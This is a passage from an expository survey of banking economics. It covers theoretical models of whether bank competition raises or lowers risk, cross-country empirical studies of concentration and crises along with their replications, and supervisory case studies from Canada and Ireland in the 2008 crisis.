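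Another model concerns competition for market share. If doubling its share would more than double a bank's profit, the bank may take risks to grow even when it is in no danger of failing. In one version of this model, a bank with a small share gambles because it has little left to lose, while the leader avoids risk. But that version assumes that a bank can recover after its share drops to zero. If it can't, the small bank no longer has that reason to gamble, and the leader has no reason to be especially cautious.

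A third example shows that more banks need not mean more competition. If customers find it costly to compare or switch banks, many single-office banks may each charge a monopoly price, whereas two banks with branches in every town may compete until neither earns any excess profit. The formula 1/(n + 2) assumes that competition increases with the number of banks, so a regulator cannot use it to predict what happens when concentration and competition rise together.

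Allen and Gale also questioned whether reducing crises is always worthwhile. In a benchmark model with perfect competition and complete financial markets, some banks fail, but only as often as is efficient. Reducing competition might prevent some of these failures and still leave people worse off. The benchmark leaves out unemployment and the costs of bankruptcy to firms, so it doesn't justify ignoring crises. More practically, they argued that crises occur once a decade or less often, while borrowers and savers pay for weak competition every year.

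### When borrowers choose the risk

In Allen and Gale's model, a bank invests its deposits directly, much as a fund buys securities. Most banks lend to firms instead, and a firm can change its plans after it gets the money. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that this difference was enough to overturn the result. In an earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), they complained that the older theory had encouraged regulators and central bankers to answer instability with mergers.

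The argument starts from an idea that Stiglitz and Weiss had applied to credit markets in 1981. A firm that must pay a high interest rate keeps little of the profit from a safe project, so it chooses a riskier one with a larger possible profit, which economists call the risk-shifting effect. A bank with a thin margin has the same incentive. Competition among banks narrows their margins, but it also lowers loan rates, which widens their borrowers' margins.

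Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal later explained in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007) that the 2005 model changed Allen and Gale's in only this respect. The same straight-line example shows the consequences. A project that returns s still succeeds with probability 1 − s, and the deposit rate still equals total deposits, D. Banks now lend all their deposits to firms, so D is also total lending. The loan rate is 1 − D, because the rate firms will pay falls as banks lend more.

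The borrower moves last. A firm that owes the loan rate expects to earn

(1 − s)(s − loan rate)

This has the same form as the bank's problem in the previous model, so the best choice satisfies 1 − s = s − loan rate. This gives s = (1 + loan rate)/2, and the project succeeds with probability (1 − loan rate)/2. Since the loan rate is 1 − D, the success probability is D/2, so more lending lowers the loan rate and makes projects safer.

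Each bank knows this when it decides how much to lend. Its margin is the loan rate minus the deposit rate, or (1 − D) − D = 1 − 2D. It earns the margin only if the projects succeed, so a bank that lends d expects a profit of

(D/2)(1 − 2D)d = ½(D − 2D²)d

One more unit of lending raises both d and D by one unit. The effect on the bank's profit is

½(D − 2D²) + ½(1 − 4D)d

At the best choice this equals zero. All banks are alike, so d = D/n. Substituting that and multiplying by 2n/D gives

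n(1 − 2D) + (1 − 4D) = 0

n + 1 = (2n + 4)D

D = (n + 1)/(2(n + 2))

The success probability is half of this, (n + 1)/(4(n + 2)). It rises from 1/6 with one bank to 3/16 with two, and approaches 1/4 as the number of banks grows. The loan rate falls from 2/3 with one bank to 5/8 with two, and approaches 1/2.

A monopolist bank fully accounts for how higher loan rates lead its borrowers to take more risk. It still restricts lending to keep the loan rate high and the deposit rate low, because the wider margin more than covers the losses from extra defaults.

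The bank's margin in this model is 1 − 2D, which works out at 1/(n + 2), exactly as in Allen and Gale's. The two examples can therefore stand side by side:

| Number of banks | Bank's margin in both models | Probability of success if the bank chooses the risk | Probability of success if borrowers choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 20% | 20% |
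| 10 | 0.08 | 8% | 23% |
| Very many | near 0 | near 0 | near 25% |

Competition narrows the margin by the same amount in both columns, but it makes banks riskier in one and safer in the other. The match at three banks is not meaningful because only the second model includes demand for loans.

In 2007, Boyd and colleagues extended the model by letting banks buy government bonds, which carry no risk from borrowers. Competition still made banks safer, but only once there were enough of them. With very few banks, loans at monopoly rates might be so likely to fail that the banks would refuse to lend and put all their deposits into bonds. Such banks would never fail, but firms could not borrow from them. A country may therefore have few crises because its banks do little lending.

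### When only some loans fail

All the calculations so far assume that a bank's investments or loans succeed or fail together. If all its loans default, the bank fails whatever interest it charges. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, dropped this assumption. When only some borrowers default, interest from the others can cover the loss. Lower loan rates make borrowers less likely to default, but they also reduce the interest income from those who repay, which is called the margin effect.

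As in Boyd and de Nicoló's model, the borrowers choose the risk. The bank has no capital, and it pays no interest on its insured deposits. Suppose it lends $1 in total at interest rate r, and a fraction x of its loans default. Each defaulted loan loses a share λ of the money lent. The bank can repay its depositors if

(1 − x)(1 + r) + x(1 − λ) ≥ 1

which simplifies to r ≥ (r + λ)x. It fails if

x > r/(r + λ)

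If a defaulted loan loses 45 percent and the interest rate is 5 percent, the bank survives as long as no more than 10 percent of its loans default. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the limit is 6.25 percent.

To find how often defaults exceed the limit, the model makes each borrower's default depend on its own luck and on luck that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy. The correlation ρ measures how much the shared part matters. Each borrower defaults with probability p. Because each bank has a very large number of loans, the borrowers' own luck averages out, and the fraction that default depends on the economy. This fraction is well above p in a bad year and below p in a good one.

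Let Φ be the cumulative probability of the normal bell curve and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If z is the luck that borrowers share, the fraction of loans that default is

x = Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × z]/√(1 − ρ))

The bank fails when z is low enough to push x above r/(r + λ). Since z itself follows the bell curve, the probability of failure is

q = Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(r/(r + λ))]/√ρ)

Competition lowers p, which makes failure less likely, but it also lowers r/(r + λ), which makes failure more likely.

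Suppose again that a defaulted loan loses 45 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, suppose each borrower defaults with probability 2 percent and the correlation is 0.2. The bank then fails with probability 2.1 percent. Now suppose competition cuts the loan rate to 3 percent, and borrowers respond by choosing safer projects, so that each defaults with probability 1.5 percent. But the bank's probability of failure rises to 3.7 percent. It would have fallen only if the borrowers' default probability had dropped below about 1.1 percent.

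The two extremes of correlation show why earlier models missed this:

- **If ρ is 1**, all loans default together, and q equals p. The margin makes no difference. In the example, competition lowers the probability of failure from 2 to 1.5 percent, as Boyd and de Nicoló would predict.
- **If ρ is 0**, the fraction of defaults is always exactly p. The bank knows its losses in advance and charges enough to cover them, so it never fails, however many rivals it has.

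Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model falls between these extremes. It shows that the margin effect must dominate once there are enough banks, because competition pushes the loan rate down towards the deposit rate and leaves banks with almost no margin to absorb even a few defaults. In a concentrated market, loan rates and margins are high, so a cut in the loan rate can help a bank more by making its borrowers safer than it hurts the bank by reducing income. As the number of banks grows, the risk of failure therefore typically falls at first and then rises, forming a U shape.

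In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's benchmark calculation, with a correlation of 0.2, the probability of failure fell as the number of banks rose to three, then increased with each additional bank. They presented these numbers as an illustration. The safest number of banks depends on how strongly borrowers respond to interest rates, how much a default costs and how closely defaults move together, so the result does not imply that a real country should have three banks.

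The model also does little to explain systemic crises as distinct from the failure of one bank. Every bank holds the same kind of loans and is exposed to the same shocks, so all the banks fail together or none does, whether a country has three banks or thirty. Small banks are as well diversified as large ones, which rules out one of the main advantages of size in the concentration–stability view. The model also leaves out contagion.

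### What decides the direction

Real banks fall between the two pure cases. They can't dictate what a firm does with a loan, but they can choose which firms to lend to. *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* (Wagner, 2010) adds this choice to the model. For any particular borrower, competition still lowers the loan rate and makes the loan safer, as in Boyd and de Nicoló's model. But this leaves the bank with less risk than it wants, so it moves its lending to riskier borrowers. It ends up with more risk than it started with, because competition has also eroded its franchise value.

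Who controls the risk therefore depends on how easily a bank can change its portfolio. Boyd and de Nicoló's result seems more likely to hold for a small-town lender with few possible customers than for a bank that can switch from business loans to property or securities within months. Although the Texas thrifts that Gan studied lent locally, they were closer to the second case because they could buy property directly.

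A wide interest margin protects a bank less when its loans tend to default together. If a bank lends to thousands of unrelated businesses, interest from the good loans can cover losses on the bad ones in most years, so losing that income to competition is dangerous. If all its borrowers depend on the price of oil, a slump may cause losses too large for any realistic margin to cover. The bank's safety then depends on how likely the slump is to ruin the borrowers, and lower loan rates help them survive it.

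A given cut in a bank's margin does more harm when the margin is already small. If the bank loses 45 percent of each loan that defaults, lowering the loan rate from 12 to 10 percent reduces the share of loans that can default before the bank fails from 21 to 18 percent. Lowering the rate from 4 to 2 percent reduces that share from 8 to 4 percent. Entry is therefore less risky in a market with high loan rates than in one where banks already earn little.

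Capital can absorb loan losses, as a margin does. If the bank in the earlier example has 8 cents of capital for each dollar of loans, it can survive defaults on up to (r + 0.08)/(r + λ) of its loans. This limit is 26 percent at an interest rate of 5 percent and 23 percent at 3 percent. With the same correlation of 0.2 and the same change in borrowers' behaviour, the probability of failure now falls slightly, from 0.05 to 0.04 percent, when competition cuts the loan rate. Without capital, the same cut raised it from 2.1 to 3.7 percent. The comparison ignores the cost of raising the capital, which was Hellmann and colleagues' main concern.

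Corbae and Levine also found that stricter limits on how much banks can borrow can offset the danger from competition, particularly if managers care about the bank's long-term value. A manager who thinks only of the next few years gives little weight to a franchise whose profits come later, however valuable it is to shareholders. In their model, more competition makes banks more fragile. Because the manager chooses the bank's risk directly, the risk-shifting effect among borrowers cannot counteract this result.

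In the model of *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, a later paper on the charter value argument, competition can lead banks to choose safer loans and still fail more often. Thinner margins bring banks closer to failure, which sometimes makes them more careful, but the lost margin outweighs the added caution. A researcher would therefore conclude that competition had made these banks safer if they measured loan quality, but not if they counted failures.

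## The first cross-country tests, 2003 to 2009

The models made opposite predictions, so economists turned to data. By about 2000 they could compare banks around the world using new lists of banking crises and Bankscope, a commercial database of banks' financial statements. The first results conflicted. Countries with concentrated banking systems seemed to have fewer crises, but banks in concentrated markets seemed closer to failure. Countries whose banks competed hard also seemed to have fewer crises.

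### Concentration and crises in 69 countries

Beck and colleagues studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, during which those countries had 47 systemic crises. They averaged each country's three-bank share over 1988 to 1997 because Bankscope kept adding banks. They then used logit regressions to estimate how concentration changed the odds of a crisis starting in a given country and year, with other factors held constant. Those factors included economic growth, inflation, interest rates, income per person, the exchange rate and earlier growth in lending. The main estimate left out the later years of each crisis, because a crisis can itself change growth, lending and concentration.

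Countries with more concentrated banking had fewer crises. The average three-bank share was 72 percent, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, roughly the gap between Malaysia and the Netherlands. An increase of that size was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the yearly probability of a crisis, which averaged 4 percent. The result held when the researchers left out sub-Saharan Africa, the large industrial economies or countries with small populations. None of their tests linked concentration to significantly more crises. They also found no sign that concentrated countries had rarer but more expensive crises, as might happen if guarantees for large banks only postponed trouble.

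There were many exceptions, as a few of the countries in the sample show:

| Country | Three-bank share, 1988–1997 | Systemic crisis, 1980–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 89% | 1990–1993 |
| Norway | 85% | 1987–1993 |
| Finland | 85% | 1991–1994 |
| Denmark | 78% | none |
| Canada | 58% | none |
| Germany | 48% | none |
| Italy | 35% | 1990–1995 |
| Japan | 24% | 1992–1997 |
| United States | 19% | 1980–1992 |

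Three of the four Nordic countries in the table had crises despite their high concentration, while Canada, with a share below the sample average, had none. In the full sample, at least one crisis occurred in 13 of the 17 countries with a share below 50 percent, 5 of the 12 between 50 and 70 percent, and 23 of the 40 above 70 percent. Countries in the middle group had crises least often, but this count ignores everything else that differed between the countries. Beck and colleagues looked for such a pattern in their regressions and did not find it. With the other factors held constant, more concentration went with fewer crises at every level above 35 percent.

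### Why concentrated countries might have fewer crises

One explanation is that banks in concentrated countries face less competition and so have more franchise value to protect. To test this, Beck and colleagues added to their regression measures of how much each country's rules restricted competition. If the explanation were right, countries with tighter restrictions should have had fewer crises, and concentration should have mattered less once the regression controlled for the restrictions.

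Countries that rejected more applications for new banks had more crises. The estimate implies that the odds of a crisis were about two and a half times as high in a country that rejected half of all applications as in one that rejected none. Countries that limited what banks could do, such as selling insurance or dealing in securities, also had more crises, perhaps because the limits kept banks from spreading their risks. Countries that scored higher on a general index of banking freedom had fewer crises. The link between concentration and fewer crises remained in all these regressions, although it was weaker in the one on rejected applications, which had data for only 21 crises.

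If weak competition does not explain why concentrated countries had fewer crises, concentration must be a proxy for something else. But the test measures rules, not how banks behave. A country may let anyone open a bank and still have three incumbents that nobody challenges. The authors accepted that some readers would find their measures too weak to rule out market power as the explanation.

They also tested whether diversification explained the link between concentration and crises. The link weakened when they controlled for the average size of a country's banks, and it was statistically insignificant when they controlled for the size of its economy. They took this as tentative evidence that concentrated systems have larger banks with more varied loans.

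The evidence for that reading is thin. Neither average bank size nor the size of the economy was associated with significantly fewer crises. If large economies are safer because they offer banks more ways to diversify, accounting for their size should have strengthened the link between concentration and fewer crises, because concentrated banking is most common in small economies. The result fits better with Jan Krahnen's suggestion, made when the authors presented the work, that concentration may be a sign of a small country. The authors also expected a ban on foreign lending to do the most harm where banks were small, but it was associated with more crises where banks were large.

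The last explanation was that a few large banks are easier to supervise. To test it, the authors controlled for the number of banks, the limits on banks' activities and the share of profits that went to each bank's main owner, who has a reason to monitor managers. None of these accounted for the link between concentration and crises, so they found no support for the explanation. However, none of the three variables measures how well supervisors did their work.

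### Reverse causality, dating and other doubts

Crises can change concentration. If governments merge failing banks, a crisis raises concentration, which would work against the result Beck and colleagues found. If large banks collapse and new ones replace them, a crisis could lower concentration and produce the result by itself. Beck and colleagues therefore repeated the test using concentration in 1988 and only the years from then on. The link remained, but this version had only 20 crises.

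The main regression also contains less independent evidence than its 989 observations suggest. There is one observation for each country and year, but each country has the same value for concentration in every year. René Stulz, in a comment published with the chapter, warned that treating the years as separate evidence could exaggerate the statistical significance of the result. The chapter reports that the result held after allowing for correlation between observations from the same country. Measuring concentration is another difficulty. The five largest banks' share of deposits, taken from a survey of regulators, had a correlation of only 0.52 with the Bankscope figures.

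Other economists questioned the crisis dates. Beck and colleagues used a list that counts the United States as in crisis from 1980 to 1992, but Stulz doubted that the savings and loan crisis had endangered the American banking system. At the same conference, Philipp Hartmann pointed out that governments may be more willing to protect banks in a concentrated system because each one is so large. A country with a concentrated system could therefore record fewer crises without having sounder banks.

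Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova (2010), in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating*, took this criticism further by comparing four widely used lists of crises, two at a time. They found that between 23 and 50 percent of starting dates appeared on only one of the two lists. They also argued that the lists mostly record when a government responded, not when banks got into trouble. As evidence, they showed that a sharp fall in bank lending made a country more likely to appear on the lists the next year.

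They then re-examined the link with concentration, which Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine had also reported in a journal article, *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006). Using data from up to 91 countries through 2002, they found no significant relationship between concentration and crises on any of the four lists. When they used sharp falls in lending or deposits instead of the lists, they found that such falls were more likely in countries with more concentrated banking systems.

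This is good evidence that the original result depends on the sample, the crisis list or the choice of controls. It is weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because lending can also fall sharply in a country with sound banks when a recession leaves firms with less reason to borrow.

The finding about entry barriers has a timing problem too. The data on rules came from a 1999 survey, after the crises, so a government might have tightened its rules because of a crisis. Beck and colleagues replied that rules had rarely changed after crises, and that most of the changes had loosened them. The same survey showed no link between strict capital rules and fewer crises. Capital may still help, because international agreements had left little difference between countries' capital rules to study.

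Stulz accepted that the study had refuted the simple claim that concentration causes crises, but not that it had shown that concentration prevents them. He also thought that having few crises was a poor measure of success. The most concentrated countries in the sample were mostly poor and had underdeveloped financial systems, and many of them might have preferred America's banks, even with the savings and loan crisis. Boyd and de Nicoló's later model also allows for a country to have few crises because its banks lend little.

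Stulz also doubted that Americans could learn much about their own largest banks from the typical country in the sample. In late 2005, US banks held derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets or on interest rates) with a face value of $96.2 trillion. Five banks held 95 percent of that total, and JP Morgan Chase alone held close to half. Very few other countries had a bank like it, so an international comparison could not show what would happen if it failed.

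### Concentration and the safety of individual banks

Gianni De Nicoló and three co-authors at the International Monetary Fund had reached a less favourable result in 2003. They found that a country's five largest banks were more fragile where banking was more concentrated. They did not study crises, but in a concentrated country the five largest banks make up most of the system, so their joint weakness would be hard to contain.

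Boyd and colleagues examined individual banks in more detail. This work first appeared in 2006, and they published it again in 2007 with the model in which banks can hold government bonds. They measured risk with the Z-score and concentration with the HHI in two very different samples.

The first sample consisted of about 2,500 small American banks in June 2003. Each operated in a single rural county, and half had assets of about $50 million or less. Such banks are far from typical, but the researchers could match each one to its local market, which national data do not allow. The markets also varied widely, from counties with many banks to 32 with only one.

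Banks in more concentrated counties had lower Z-scores, even after the researchers controlled for bank size, costs, local market size, unemployment and the importance of farming. These banks earned higher profits, consistent with the franchise value argument, but their profits also varied more, and they held no more capital than other banks.

An increase in the variability of a bank's returns could outweigh an increase in its profit. A bank with a return of 1 percent, equity of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 0.5 points has a Z-score of 22. If its return and standard deviation both rise by a fifth, to 1.2 percent and 0.6 points, the score falls to about 19. The extra profit adds little because equity makes up most of the bank's cushion against losses.

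The second sample covered about 2,700 banks in 134 countries from 1993 to 2004. It left out the United States, western Europe and Japan, where a national market was hard to define. Again, more concentration went with lower Z-scores. The result held when the researchers compared each bank only with itself as concentration in its country changed, which rules out lasting differences between banks as the explanation. A one-standard-deviation increase in the HHI lowered the Z-score by 3.5 points, or about 8 percent of the average.

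The main reason here was that banks in countries with concentrated banking markets held less capital, whereas a bank protecting a valuable franchise should hold more. In both samples, banks in concentrated markets also lent out a smaller share of their assets.

The American result has two weaknesses. The Z-scores cover only twelve quarters, a calm and profitable period for US banks. And the most concentrated counties tended to be small farming areas, where one bad harvest might affect most borrowers. The researchers controlled for the share of people living on farms, but this may not capture the whole difference. They also found no sign that local conditions had influenced concentration. But that check relied on outside factors that were assumed to affect a bank's risk only through concentration, and in most cases those factors failed a standard test of that assumption.

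These findings do not directly contradict those of Beck and colleagues. Where there are many banks, each may have a high Z-score and still fail with the rest because they are exposed to the same risks. In a country with a concentrated banking system, each bank may run more risk, but the government may support a weak one before the trouble counts as a crisis. Neither study measured how similar the banks' loans were or how much government support the banks expected, so their results can't show whether these factors explain the difference.

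### Measuring competition directly

All these studies measured concentration, although the theories are mostly about competition. Klaus Schaeck, Martin Čihák and Simon Wolfe tried to separate the two by using the H-statistic, which is higher where competition is stronger. A chapter of Schaeck's doctoral thesis, *Econometric Analyses of Banking Stability* (2006), contains an early version of their study, covering 38 countries from 1980 to 2003. It uses logit regressions and duration models that estimate how long a country goes before a crisis.

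Countries with a higher H-statistic had fewer crises and went longer without one. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 1.8 percentage point drop in the yearly probability of a crisis, which averaged just under 5 percent. Concentration had no significant effect once the regression included competition. The published version, *Are competitive banking systems more stable?* (2009), covers 45 countries. It again linked competition to fewer crises, but it linked concentration to more crises, the reverse of what Beck and colleagues had found.

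Concentration and the H-statistic were almost unrelated in Schaeck's thesis, with a correlation of 0.15 across its observations. The United States had the lowest H-statistic of the 38 countries, at 0.41, although it had the least concentrated banking system in Beck and colleagues' sample. Turkey and Japan had the next lowest values, and their concentration was also fairly low. All three countries had crises. A few countries like these can make crises look more common both where concentration is low and where competition is weak. The low American value may reflect the fact that many American banks had little local competition, or the H-statistic may be a poor measure of competition.

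Another problem was that the H-statistics came from data for 1994 to 2001, but the authors applied them to every year from 1980. Schaeck argued that competition had probably changed little because regulation had changed little. But American banks faced far more competition in 1994 than in 1980, after the states had lifted their limits on branching.

Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020) later repeated the work in *Are Competitive Banking Systems Really More Stable?* and reproduced the published results exactly with the original data. They then downloaded the same variables again for the same countries and years. The providers had since revised some of the numbers, and the effect of the H-statistic was now too small to matter much in practice and no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Extending the period to 2011, using newer estimates of competition or replacing crises with the Z-score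 did not restore the effect.

Their results on concentration were less settled. A first draft by Das, Bandarnayake and Reed (2017) had confirmed that concentration was associated with more crises. In *A Replication of “Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?”* (2018), the same economists reported that the answer depended on the method, the variables and the measure of stability. If revisions to the data can remove a result, it is too fragile to guide merger policy. The replication leaves this measure of concentration with no clear link to crises in either direction, so it does not show that competition is dangerous.

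In 2009, Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss studied more than 8,000 banks in 23 developed countries, measuring the riskiness of each bank's loans separately from the safety of the bank as a whole. Banks with more market power had riskier loans, as Boyd and de Nicoló would predict. But they were safer overall, partly because they held more capital.

For example, suppose one bank expects to lose 2 percent of its loans in a bad year and has capital of 6 percent, while another expects to lose 3 percent and has capital of 10 percent. The second bank has worse loans, but it would have 7 percent capital left after the bad year, compared with 4 percent for the first. A researcher who looked only at bad loans would wrongly conclude that the first bank was safer.

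Profit raises both the Lerner index and the Z-score, which may partly explain the result on overall safety. The result on capital is less exposed to this problem, but two other studies found the reverse. Boyd and colleagues found that banks in concentrated countries held less capital in their international sample. In another chapter of the thesis, Schaeck found that banks in ten European countries held more capital where the H-statistic indicated stronger competition. The three studies covered different countries and measured different things.

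The effect of competition may also differ from one country to another. In 2013, Thorsten Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens found that an increase in competition had a larger effect on banks' risk-taking where deposit insurance was more generous, where rules kept banks to a narrower range of activities, where banks earned their income in similar ways and where lenders shared more information about borrowers. An average across dozens of countries hides these differences, and it can change when researchers add or drop a few countries, even if they measure competition and risk correctly.

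## Concentrated banking systems and their supervisors in the 2008 crisis

One argument for the concentration–stability view is that a few large banks are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. Beck and colleagues found no support for this in their cross-country data, though their test was indirect. The 2008 financial crisis offers case evidence from Canada, Ireland and Iceland, which each had a few dominant banks and one main banking supervisor. No Canadian bank failed, while most Irish-owned banks needed state capital and Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within days of each other. Official investigators in Ireland and Iceland later examined what the supervisors had known and done.

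### The case for having fewer banks to watch

If a country has 60 bank examiners and 600 banks, each examiner must cover ten banks, but if it has only six banks, a team of ten can work full-time on each. Examiners who deal with the same managers for years also learn whose forecasts to trust, and the managers know they will face the same people next year. In an emergency, the central bank can get the heads of all the important banks into one room.

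Figures on the cost of supervision fit the argument that concentrated banking systems are easier to supervise. *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) cites a comparison for 2005 in which supervision cost €177 per million euros of assets in the United States, which had thousands of banks, but €14 in Ireland, €13 in France, €10 in the United Kingdom and €7 in Germany. A low figure may also mean that supervisors were not examining banks closely, however, and all five countries had to rescue banks in the crisis.

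The number of banks is also a poor measure of the work facing the 60 examiners in the example. If six banks own everything that 600 used to own, there are just as many loans to check. Large banks are also more likely than small ones to trade derivatives or run foreign subsidiaries, for example. Under the international capital rules known as Basel II, they could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and supervisors had to judge whether the models were sound. Honohan and colleagues point out that a country must design its rules and adapt international ones however few banks it has.

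Large banks may also gain influence over their supervisor. Economists call it regulatory capture when a supervisor comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because examiners may hope for a better-paid job at a bank or rely on its specialists to explain its business to them. A large bank can complain to ministers, and if it holds a quarter of the country's deposits, the supervisor may fear that a public penalty would start a run. Examiners who deal with the same managers for years can become better informed, but they can also come to see the business as the managers do.

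In a country with a single bank supervisor, a mistaken belief at that agency can affect the oversight of every bank. The United States had several federal and state supervisors, which reduced this danger but let banks shop for a lenient one. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would oversee it. Within a year it was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

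### Canada and the United States

Canada's six largest banks held about 90 percent of the country's bank assets in 2008. One agency, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, supervised them all. Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2015), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, trace the country's stability to the early nineteenth century. They argue that financial systems are path-dependent, meaning early choices shape what is possible later.

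Canadian banks could open branches widely from the start, and the constitution of 1867 gave the national government authority over banking. A few nationwide banks came to dominate. By the end of the twentieth century they had absorbed most mortgage lending and investment banking, so the main sources of systemic risk lay inside firms that one regulator oversaw closely. In the United States, states chartered their own banks and restricted branching. Because the banks were small and weak, more finance moved to securities markets, investment banks and money market funds, under several competing regulators. Much of the panic of 2008 took place there, outside ordinary banking.

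In this account, concentration helped Canada by bringing risky activities within one supervisor's view. But Canada also differed from the United States in other ways that could have kept its banks safe.

The oldest difference is nationwide branching, which gave Canadian banks the regional diversification that most American banks lacked. No Canadian bank failed during the Great Depression. Modern supervision cannot explain that record, because the country had no deposit insurance, no central bank until 1935 and only a small federal inspection office. The two Canadian banks that failed in 1985 were small lenders based in Alberta, where a fall in oil prices had hurt many borrowers at once. Parliament created the present supervisor two years later.

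Mortgage rules differed too. In 2008 a Canadian bank had to insure any mortgage with a down payment of less than 20 percent, and the government backed most of the insurance. Canadian banks also kept more of their mortgages instead of selling them to investors, so they had more reason to care whether borrowers could repay. Loans to borrowers with poor credit remained a small part of the market. The insurance moved some of the risk to taxpayers, which could have encouraged careless lending if the insurers had set looser conditions.

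A third difference was a simple limit on borrowing. Canada's supervisor generally allowed a bank to hold assets of no more than 20 times its capital, so the bank needed at least 5 cents of capital for each dollar of assets. Some large American investment banks had assets of about 30 times their capital, or about 3.3 cents of capital per dollar. A 4 percent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out the capital of a bank at 30 times, but not of a bank at 20 times. The United States had a similar limit for commercial banks, but it did not cover the investment banks.

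Mortgage rules and borrowing limits do not depend on concentration, because a government could apply the same ones to thousands of banks. Nationwide branching is harder to separate from concentration, because banks that can expand across a country tend to buy one another. The move into investment banking depended partly on law. Canada began letting its banks buy securities firms in 1987, whereas the United States kept commercial and investment banking largely apart until the 1990s. Bordo and colleagues make a good case that these features developed together, but comparing two countries cannot show how much each contributed.

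Canada's supervisor also faced an easier test than supervisors elsewhere, since Canadian house prices dipped only briefly. Not all the banks were cautious. CIBC, one of the largest, lost billions of dollars on securities tied to American mortgages and had to raise new capital in early 2008. The government then helped the whole system by buying about C$69 billion of insured mortgages, which gave the banks cash when other lenders were holding back.

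Canada had not always welcomed more concentration, either. In 1998 the finance minister blocked two mergers that would have combined four of the five largest banks into two, partly because the government would have had fewer options if a merged bank later got into trouble.

### Ireland

Ireland's banking was also concentrated. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland were the two largest Irish-owned lenders, followed by Anglo Irish Bank and a few smaller institutions. One agency, the Financial Regulator, supervised them from 2003. Two official reports explain how nearly all of them came to need public money. Patrick Honohan, the governor of the central bank, led the first. He took office after the crisis, but several of his team were central bank staff, so the central bank was partly investigating itself. Peter Nyberg wrote the second, *Misjudging Risk* (2011), for the Commission of Investigation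 into the Banking Sector in Ireland.

The regulator assigned few people to its large banks. Honohan and colleagues report that in 2005 three people supervised both Bank of Ireland and Anglo, while two supervised Allied Irish Banks and another sizeable lender. Another three supervised eight other institutions and a branch, and a separate team of four inspected firms across the industry. From 2003 to 2008 the banking supervision department grew from about 45 people to 48, while the assets of the banks it oversaw grew from €575 billion to €1,412 billion. Assets per employee rose from about €13 billion to €29 billion.

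Although a few banks dominated domestic lending in Ireland, the regulator still had to supervise about 80 licensed institutions, which was one reason its staffing was thin. In 2005 the regulator also moved five people, 11 percent of the department, to work on Basel II and European affairs. It had trouble hiring specialists because banks paid more, so middle managers with limited expertise often had to question senior bankers backed by teams of experts.

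But the two reports suggest that more staff would not have been enough. The Irish Commission of Investigation observed that the regulator already had the figures it needed and had not asked for a substantial increase in supervisory staff. By early 2006 four of the six institutions in the study had exceeded official limits on lending to the property sector, and the regulator knew this but let them continue. Enforcing the limits would have cut the banks' property exposure by about €62 billion, after adjusting for risk. Honohan and colleagues also doubted that extra staff would have achieved much as long as the regulator relied on persuasion.

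That approach rested on trust in well-run banks. Supervisors checked whether a bank had suitable committees and procedures, and seldom estimated how much it could lose. In December 2007 they examined how five banks were handling loans to five large property developers. All the banks said they were not worried about repayment. Yet one bank had underestimated a developer's debt to another lender by about €1 billion. Another bank had counted more than €100 million of its own lending to a developer as part of his net worth. The inspectors recorded these problems, but the meetings to discuss their findings lasted only 20 to 30 minutes.

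When supervisors pressed a bank, they rarely followed through. In August 2000 an official wrote that one firm had "failings at every level" and recommended tough action. For the next eight years the authorities exchanged letters with the firm, accepted its promises and found similar problems again. Before 2008, the regulator imposed no penalty on any bank for breaking prudential rules. Senior officials sometimes dropped their staff's demands after a bank complained to them directly. Industry lobbying also helped defeat two attempts to put stricter duties on directors.

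Honohan and colleagues thought this pattern might partly be regulatory capture. They found no evidence of corruption, and the people they interviewed rejected the idea that political connections had protected bankers. The authorities also had a conflict of interest, because the law required them to promote Irish financial services as well as keep banks safe. They hesitated to act partly because they feared that Irish banks would lose business to foreign ones or that a strong warning would cause confidence to collapse.

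The size of the banks explains only some of this deference. The Irish Commission found that the regulator had been just as hesitant with Irish Nationwide, a building society much smaller than the two main banks, despite years of serious concerns about how it was run. Outsiders with no such ties to the banks made the same mistake, as when an International Monetary Fund review praised the Irish system in 2006. The Irish parliament's inquiry report, *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), criticised the nearly universal belief, never properly tested, that the property boom would end in a "soft landing". A supervisor may go easy on banks because it sincerely shares their optimism, and this is hard to distinguish from capture.

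The Irish banks all bet on property. Property-related loans grew from less than 45 percent of lending to Irish businesses and households in 2002 to more than 60 percent in 2008. Deposits did not grow as fast as lending, so the banks borrowed heavily abroad. Irish house prices had been falling for more than 18 months when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and lenders around the world cut back.

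Competition had pushed the banks towards this shared exposure. In 1999 Bank of Scotland entered the mortgage market with much lower rates, and foreign-owned lenders later introduced no-deposit mortgages. Anglo grew quickly by lending to developers, and larger rivals lowered their lending standards to keep up with its profits. Ireland's banking system was therefore both concentrated and fiercely competitive, and its crisis supports the competition–fragility view more clearly than the concentration–fragility view.

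This case also poses a problem for the franchise-value argument. The combined market value of the four listed banks rose from €20.4 billion in January 2000 to €57.4 billion in February 2007, so their owners had more to lose. Some senior bankers and directors lost large sums of their own money in the crash, which suggests that they had not knowingly gambled at the state's expense. The prospect of losing a valuable bank discourages owners and managers only from taking risks they recognise.

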